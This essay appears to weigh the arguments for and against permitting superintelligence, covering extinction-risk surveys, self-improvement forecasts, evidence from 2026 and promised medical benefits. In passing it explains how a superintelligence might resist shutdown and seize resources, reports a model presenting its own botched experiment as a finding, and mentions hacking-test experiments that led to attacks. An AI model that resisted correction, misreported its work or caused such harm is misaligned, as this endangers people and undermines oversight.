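# Should humanity permit the development of superintelligence? The arguments in favour and how they hold up

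## What would it mean to permit superintelligence, and how dangerous do people think it is?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim to build it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to forbid it.

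Permitting superintelligence mostly means leaving things as they are. A company may develop it unless a law or treaty stops it, and so far the proposals to do that, such as the ban Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward in the United States, have not been adopted.

Most AI in use before the 2020s was narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do roughly any intellectual task a capable human can. Superintelligence lies beyond that, though perhaps not far beyond. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, argues that AI would not stay at the human level for long. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any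 human player. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example shows that AI can surpass human ability quickly, but not that it will do so in science or politics.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It is a problem because a modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from rules that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably determine the system's goals from those numbers.

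Extinction risk here means the probability that superintelligence leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what humanity could have become, for instance by losing all control over their future.

An AI could kill people even if nobody meant it to be hostile. A very capable system pursuing almost any large goal would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to keep people from switching it off or building a rival. If its goals give no weight to human survival, people could die as a side effect, much as animals drown when engineers flood a valley for a dam.

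### Now, later or never

People who argue about permitting superintelligence often misunderstand each other, because humanity has at least three options: build it as soon as possible, build it later once certain conditions hold, or never build it. An argument against never building it, such as that it might cure most diseases, doesn't by itself support building it as soon as possible.

The best-known opponents of superintelligence have not argued for a permanent ban. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is limited to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, drafted a treaty that would halt development,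 possibly for decades, until developers can proceed safely. The draft counts the useful AI that the world would forgo in the meantime as a cost. Someone could hold this position and still want superintelligence eventually.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, has the same structure. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold:

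1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The signers are an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. In its report on the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right.

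The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how much public support would count as "strong". If the public never gave that support, the prohibition would be permanent, so someone who wants superintelligence never built could sign the Statement as readily as someone who wants it built in 2050.

Not everyone inside the companies favours going as fast as possible, either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules that would slow every company together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to build superintelligence, who should build it and on what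 conditions.

### The comparison behind the case for permission

The basic case for permitting superintelligence is that its likely benefits outweigh its likely harms, both measured against what would happen under a prohibition. Simple algebra shows what this claim depends on.

Suppose a superintelligence that turns out well is worth V to humanity, compared with a world that never has one, and a superintelligence that kills everyone is a loss of L. If building one now has a probability r of killing everyone, its expected value is (1 − r)V − rL. Permission then has a higher expected value than a prohibition that lasts forever, works perfectly and imposes no burdens, as long as r is below V/(V + L). That threshold is 50% if V and L are equal, and 10% if L is nine times V.

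But most opponents propose to wait, so the better comparison is with building later. Say that waiting lowers the risk from r to s and has a cost D, which includes the people who die before the cures arrive. Building now then beats building later only if

D > (r − s)(V + L).

The case for waiting depends on how much of the risk waiting would remove. A 2% risk could be a strong reason to wait if ten years of work would eliminate it, but a 10% risk that research can't lower is no reason to wait, though it may be a reason never to build superintelligence.

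Each of the common arguments for permission supplies a piece of this. The claim that superintelligence would bring vast benefits raises V, and D with it. The claim that it is easy to make safe lowers r, so waiting would achieve less. The claim that humanity could repair its mistakes also lowers r, because it implies that things could go wrong without staying wrong. Other people don't dispute r but argue about what to weigh against it. Some think a real chance of a much longer life is worth a real chance of an early death. Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, deny that L is large.

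Three further arguments concern the world in which superintelligence is prohibited. If someone will build it anyway, a ban does not reduce the risk to s, and may mean that a less careful builder develops it. If enforcing a ban does serious damage, that damage counts against prohibition. And if superintelligence is too distant to be worth prohibiting, the worlds with and without a ban hardly differ for now, and the calculation is premature.

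Even if the expected value favours building superintelligence, it may be wrong for a few companies to take that gamble on behalf of everyone else when most people have not been asked.

### How likely people think extinction is

The standard source for r is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, gave each respondent one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

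| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Because the question includes disempowerment, these figures are for existential risk, and the figure for extinction alone would be somewhat lower. The median for losing control of AI is twice the median for AI ending humanity in any way, even though losing control is only one of those ways and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Evidently the wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked the question.

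Respondents' answers also varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the most general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with far less spread. This result is hardly independent evidence because, as Kauk notes, the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls.

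Only 15% of those invited took part in the survey, so a common suspicion is that worried people were more likely to respond. Grace replies in a later *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This answers the charge of bias fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that respondents were guessing.

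The 5% figure is also hard to use in the comparison above, which requires the chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence soon. A plain forecast also factors in the chance that nobody manages to build it. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, will answer 5% but should be strongly against building it.

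In a question more relevant to this comparison, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to give probabilities for outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

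The newest expert figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, a smaller disaster than extinction. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030. The median was 10% if progress is rapid, the scenario relevant to superintelligence, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

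Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress may have shifted too. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

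The heads of AI companies have given higher numbers than the typical researcher, for vaguer outcomes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI gives no figure in these sources, but Scher and colleagues quote him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Estimates from outside the companies vary more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by "doom".

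Specialists had discussed these numbers for years before a few posts on the social network X made them front-page news. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Their colleague Samuel Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the posts. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a further post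 in which Hubinger said the risk from present models is low. The worry is superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure isn't based on data and that writing it as a percentage makes it seem more authoritative than it is. The objection is fair, and the article is inadvertently an example of how loosely people handle these numbers, since it changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Grace replies to this kind of criticism that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that allows a technology is also relying on a guess about its harms, though an unwritten one. Grace claims only that the survey's numbers refute the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried, not that they are reliable.

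The computer scientist Cal Newport answered the Anthropic employees within days, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport largely accepts that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that nobody knows how to make one, or even whether it is possible, and that the companies are doing real but lesser damage by pursuing it with reckless experiments. If Newport is right, the 10% estimate concerns a machine that nobody is close to building, and a law against it would have nothing to prohibit for now.

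## Is superintelligence too distant or too vague to be worth prohibiting?

AI companies are building large language models (LLMs), such as Claude and ChatGPT, which learn to predict text and then receive further training on tasks. Newport thinks that superintelligence is many key inventions away and that enlarging these models won't be nearly enough to reach it. The companies expect their models to make the missing inventions by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s and that lets people skip the technical details.

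In June 2026 Yann LeCun, whose estimate of the risk is among the lowest, compared banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so the drafters would have had nothing to stop and little idea what to write. But the ban would also have held back almost nothing before the 1930s, and governments could have repealed it once engineers understood jets better. The possible harm also differs in scale, because a failed jet engine kills the people on one aircraft, while superintelligence might kill everyone.

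### How fast could AI improve itself?

The process the companies are counting on is called recursive self-improvement: an AI that is good at AI research builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. A detailed philosophical case against it comes from Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The target is the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's. That requires extraordinary growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, whereas in one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom it takes less than eighteen months. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

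1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and rapid growth usually levels off. A famous model from 1960 had the world's population reaching infinity in 2026.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow everything down. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
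4. Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

An equation of Bostrom's, which Thorstad discusses, helps to locate the disagreement:

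rate of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to their intelligence. If the difficulty of making further improvements stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace. If it rises faster than that, progress slows. Thorstad is surely right that the difficulty will rise, but drugs and transistors are weak evidence of how steeply it will rise in AI research.

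The fifth reason depends on how progress is measured. Thorstad cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The linear gain in rating was also enough to take the programs past every human player.

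Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the intelligence explosion afterwards. The proposed bans define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, and AI could reach that level over twenty years of ordinary progress, without an explosion. If Thorstad is right, people will have more warning, but there may still be something to prohibit.

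### Does it matter if AI spreads slowly?

In their essay and newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow, even if research speeds up. Before a new capability changes society, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They argue that better models can't remove these delays. For the same reason, they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

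Some of their best evidence comes from decisions that affect people's lives. Of about fifty uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most rely on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but later missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, while the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

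The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which quotes these examples, replies that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI systems, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group, whose forecasts of AI progress are among the fastest, is most concerned about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can start using a new model to design the next one the same day.

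Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point in part, as it applies to human misuse. In their May 2026 post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm with it. An AI that had escaped its developer's control wouldn't need to wait either. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs and growth, but it gives little reason to expect that a loss of control would be gradual. Against that danger, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other arguments, chiefly that people can control AI without aligning it and can make society more resilient.

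They also consider superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". In their view, it is incoherent because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and impossible because human limitations are great enough for AI to leave people far behind at only a few tasks, such as chess. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections. This prediction could turn out false, which makes it more useful than the complaint about definitions.

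The AI Futures Project answers that complaint with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size could mean height, weight or volume, and these can rank two things differently, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The reply works for extreme cases, but people already disagree about cases near the boundary. OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared in September that AGI had arrived, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but two months later Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called a newer model "almost" AGI. This is a problem for whoever has to draft the law, but superintelligence could be dangerous even if no one has defined it precisely.

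### The evidence at the end of 2026

The best evidence that superintelligence is near comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Lichtenberg reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in response that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same obstacles to take a long time to overcome.

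Broader measures are rising too. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace, the best score would have risen by two or three points in the nine weeks between the two releases. One jump doesn't establish a trend, though, and Epoch revises its scores. Lee first put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index also has no threshold for superintelligence.

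Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that models excel where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics, and that much AI research can be checked this way because a researcher can test whether a new method trains a better model. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does.

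AI is already speeding up AI development inside the companies that build it. Patel cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably largely because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

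The models do much worse outside such tasks. Epoch tested six of them on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how models failed in an earlier round. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

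That mistake is awkward for Patel, since designing an experiment and noticing that it has gone wrong is a large part of AI research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, but argues that narrow progress in AI research would soon bring general progress. Some of the gaps are also closing. Hong and colleagues had to drop one chart-making task from their test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects AI can complete to a paying client's standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on it has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, which means that even the best AI still falls short on about five projects in six.

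Forecasters who know all this still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. They disagree mainly about whether AI can make itself enormously better without new computer chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely within three years, and Erdil thinks it is perhaps 10–20% likely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

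Nobody has shown that success at problems with checkable answers carries over to everything else, so the record does not show that superintelligence is close. But it no longer justifies confidence that superintelligence is far away. Even Erdil, the sceptic in that debate, gives the fast scenario a higher probability than most people would accept for a disaster.

### What distance implies for a ban

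If superintelligence is impossible, a law that forbids only superintelligence would do no good, but it wouldn't deprive anyone of anything either. The claim that superintelligence is far off can therefore be a reason to oppose a ban only if the ban has harmful side effects.

The earlier comparison can be extended to show this. Let G be the net gain from waiting, if superintelligence is in fact within reach: the reduction in risk, (r − s)(V + L), minus the cost of delay, D. Let p be the probability that someone could build superintelligence while the ban is in force, and B the burdens the ban imposes whether or not anyone could. The ban is worth having if

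pG > B.

Distance makes p smaller but doesn't affect whether G is positive, which depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much waiting would help. If G is a hundred times B, a ban is justified whenever p is above 1%, and Erdil's estimate for the next three years is at least 10%. To reject a ban because superintelligence is distant, a sceptic has to show that B is large as well as that p is small.

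Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burdens of restricting AI are large. They write that precautionary restrictions fall on companies rather than on the people who misuse their products, and can cut the public off from useful tools. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rival states can catch up within months, so any restriction would keep weakening. Their argument is mainly about keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, but it also applies to a ban on superintelligence if the only way to enforce one is to restrict the computing and research that also produce ordinary AI.

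A ban would also take up legislators' limited time, and could discredit later warnings if superintelligence then failed to appear for decades. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan for superintelligence, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Because a treaty can take years to negotiate, even someone who expects full automation in 2040 has a reason to start preparing one now.

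Newport draws a different conclusion from the same scepticism. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's experiments aimed at a high score on a hacking test led to attacks on the AI platform Hugging Face. Newport blames the company's belief that it is in a race to superintelligence, doubts that such companies can reform themselves, and wants outside intervention. Newport expects little to be lost, because many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that predict protein shapes or drive cars, have little to do with LLMs. That argument is harder to make now that an LLM has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, someone who agrees with Newport that superintelligence is a fairy tale could consistently support a law that stops companies from trying to build it.

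## How large would the benefits be, and do they require superintelligence?

Newport expects the public to lose little if a law stops the race to superintelligence, but people who want superintelligence built think the public would lose decades of healthy life.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and to restore old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. An aligned superintelligence could also help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that everyone will die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year.

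Sam Altman makes an even broader promise in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and says that with good governance, people could then in theory have anything else.

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the most detailed case. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works for weeks without supervision, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Within 5–10 years, it would bring the progress in biology and medicine that human researchers would otherwise make in 50–100. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and prevent Alzheimer's. Cancer deaths might fall by 95% or more, and people might live to 150.

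### How intelligence would turn into cures

Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Because most discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI systems could pursue many of them at once, designing experiments and directing laboratory robots or human technicians. Amodei guesses that they would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

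The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because biologists in the 1980s had many odd features of bacteria to choose from, and it is obvious only in hindsight which one deserved attention. Still, an AI that had read everything and could follow up thousands of leads at once would have an advantage in this kind of search.

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because intelligence isn't the only thing research needs. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Good data is scarce, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and both the law and physics limit what researchers can do.

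Even a tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve. By Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, the steps that nobody can speed up would have to take no more than a tenth of the original time. Developing a drug takes up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Phase III, the last and largest stage of testing, takes one to four years by itself. Running more trials side by side would produce more drugs per year, but each drug would still have to complete its own trial.

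Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to detect the effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could approve a typical AI-designed drug in about a year.

That is plausible for a vaccine against a common infection, because a trial can soon compare how many people fall ill with and without it. It is much less plausible for ageing, because nobody can confirm within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150, and some harms might take decades to appear. Amodei suggests measuring ageing through reliable biological markers instead, but researchers would first have to find those markers and show that they predict how long people live. Longer life is therefore among the least certain of the promised benefits,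 although Bostrom's calculation of how much risk people should tolerate depends heavily on it.

The cancer forecast, too, would require AI to do more than speed up the current trend. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64–87% in fifty to a hundred years, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

Manufacturing is a further limit, because abundance requires building factories and power stations. Altman expects robots to take over this work and build more robots, once people have made the first million or so by conventional means. On politics, Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance peace or democracy in the way it should advance health, and he notes that it could give dictators better propaganda and surveillance.

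### Could a superintelligence solve problems that people can't?

The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha, who is more sceptical, asks in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) whether the promised benefits justify large risks. The question is aimed particularly at the proposal to use more energy on AI now in the hope that superintelligence will fix the climate later.

The argument is a dilemma. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, De Villiers-Botha treats intelligence as many abilities rather than one. An AI that was superb at all of them might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited AI is easier to imagine, but it might lack an ability the problem requires. Problems such as poverty and climate change also persist largely because solving them would require many people and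 governments to act against their short-term interests. A solution would need to be effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution.

This is a good objection to the broadest promises. Governments already know that burning less coal would slow climate change, so a cleverer adviser might not help much. But the objection is weaker in medicine. A company can develop and sell a cancer drug without persuading every country to cooperate, and as Amodei points out, people generally use new medicines once they exist. Even climate change could become easier to address if AI made clean energy so cheap that countries chose it out of self-interest.

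The other half of the dilemma has held up less well. De Villiers-Botha doubts that skill with language will carry over to scientific creativity, but language models have since proved famous conjectures. The concern that a maximally intelligent system would be too slow also doesn't matter if AI only has to be much better than human scientists to be useful.

De Villiers-Botha also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. On this view, an AI that can solve problems people can't must be free to set its own goals and decide what to investigate, so it could set goals that are bad for people. If this is right, developers can't get the cures without the autonomy that makes superintelligence dangerous. However, an AI might choose intermediate goals freely while keeping a fixed final one, and the paper doesn't show that this is impossible.

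De Villiers-Botha concludes that failure is much more likely than success and that the risk is unacceptable. The second claim does not follow from the first alone, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth some risk. How much risk it is worth depends on what people could have without superintelligence.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

AI well short of superintelligence has already changed some parts of science. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In hospitals, AI mostly reads images. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese review of AI in medicine, cites a count of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised, 723 of them for radiology.

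The most striking clinical result comes from a vaccine against melanoma, a skin cancer. Reuters' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026) describes a trial of 1,137 high-risk patients in which the vaccine, given with an existing drug, reduced the cancer's recurrence and spread. The companies make a different vaccine for each patient, and AI helps choose which features of the tumour to target, a useful but limited role in a treatment that people designed.

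No drug that AI discovered or designed has full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026. The tracker's details on the two leading candidates show how far the label can stretch:

| | Zasocitinib | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Psoriasis | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs |
| What AI did | Machine learning, combined with physics simulations, helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | Generative AI found both the protein to attack and the molecule that attacks it |
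| Results so far | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | In 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 mL on the top dose and fell by 20 mL on placebo |
| Next step | FDA decision in early 2027 | Main results of a Phase III trial, around October 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the stronger results, but a senior scientist at the company that discovered it rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib can more reasonably be called an AI drug, but there is much less evidence for it.

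Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a review in a leading pharmacology journal called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at proposing drugs, but these drugs, like others, often fail to get past Phase II, the first proper test of whether a drug helps patients. Only about a third of all drugs get past that phase. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

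This record is a better test of older AI than of newer AI. Chemists identified zasocitinib in 2020, about seven years before the FDA's expected decision, so a drug designed by a 2026 model could hardly have reached patients yet. If a good molecule needs seven years to reach a decision, even a much more capable designer can save only the time before those years begin, unless it also speeds up testing or reduces the failure rate.

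Whether it could do so depends on why drugs fail. A drug that fails in Phase II usually doesn't work in patients the way its designers expected. An AI that understood the human body better would make fewer such mistakes, which is a reason to want more capable AI. But the chemist and writer Derek Lowe, whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, doubts that anyone can clean up the existing data on cells well enough for AI to learn from it. If Lowe is right, medicine needs new measurements more than it needs smarter AI. One investor they asked adds that the biggest costs lie in recruiting patients and running trials at hundreds of sites, and expects AI to help only slightly.

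Several start-ups already use AI less advanced than superintelligence to predict which drugs will fail in human trials, by simulating the trials on virtual patients. The drug industry spends some $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that enter them, according to *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026). One start-up got five of six forecasts right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug whose manufacturer had predicted annual sales of $5 billion. Six forecasts are too few to prove much. If 70% of such trials fail, someone who always predicted failure would get at least five of six right about 42% of the time.

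So the achievements of 2026 support continuing to use and improve AI in medicine. They offer less support for developing superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how much today's models can contribute, and medical progress is limited partly by how long trials take.

### Now or never?

Bostrom's slogan compares building superintelligence with never building it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity could build superintelligence later, so "now or never" is a false choice. They say that in the meantime, sick and dying people would have a better chance with ordinary medical research, narrow AI and brain preservation than with a machine that would probably kill them.

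They are clearly right that humanity as a whole can wait, and Bostrom's paper itself compares different lengths of delay. But a particular person of 85 may not be able to wait. A cure that arrives in 2060 is no use to somebody who dies in 2035. Each of the three alternatives should therefore be judged by how much of the benefit it would eventually deliver and how much of it would come in time for people alive today.

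Ordinary research could eventually deliver many of these benefits. Amodei himself estimates that human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half. His forecast consists largely of advances that people would make anyway, brought forward by several decades. This makes the forecast more credible, but it also means that much of the benefit of superintelligence would be speed. Ordinary research would be too slow for most adults alive today, who will die before a century of progress has passed.

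Narrow AI could speed up research without creating a system that has plans of its own. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts molecular structures, so nobody needs to worry that it will resist being switched off. But Amodei argues that narrow tools are the wrong model for what AI could do, because a tool that analyses data can't decide which data to collect, whereas a "virtual biologist" could run the whole research process.

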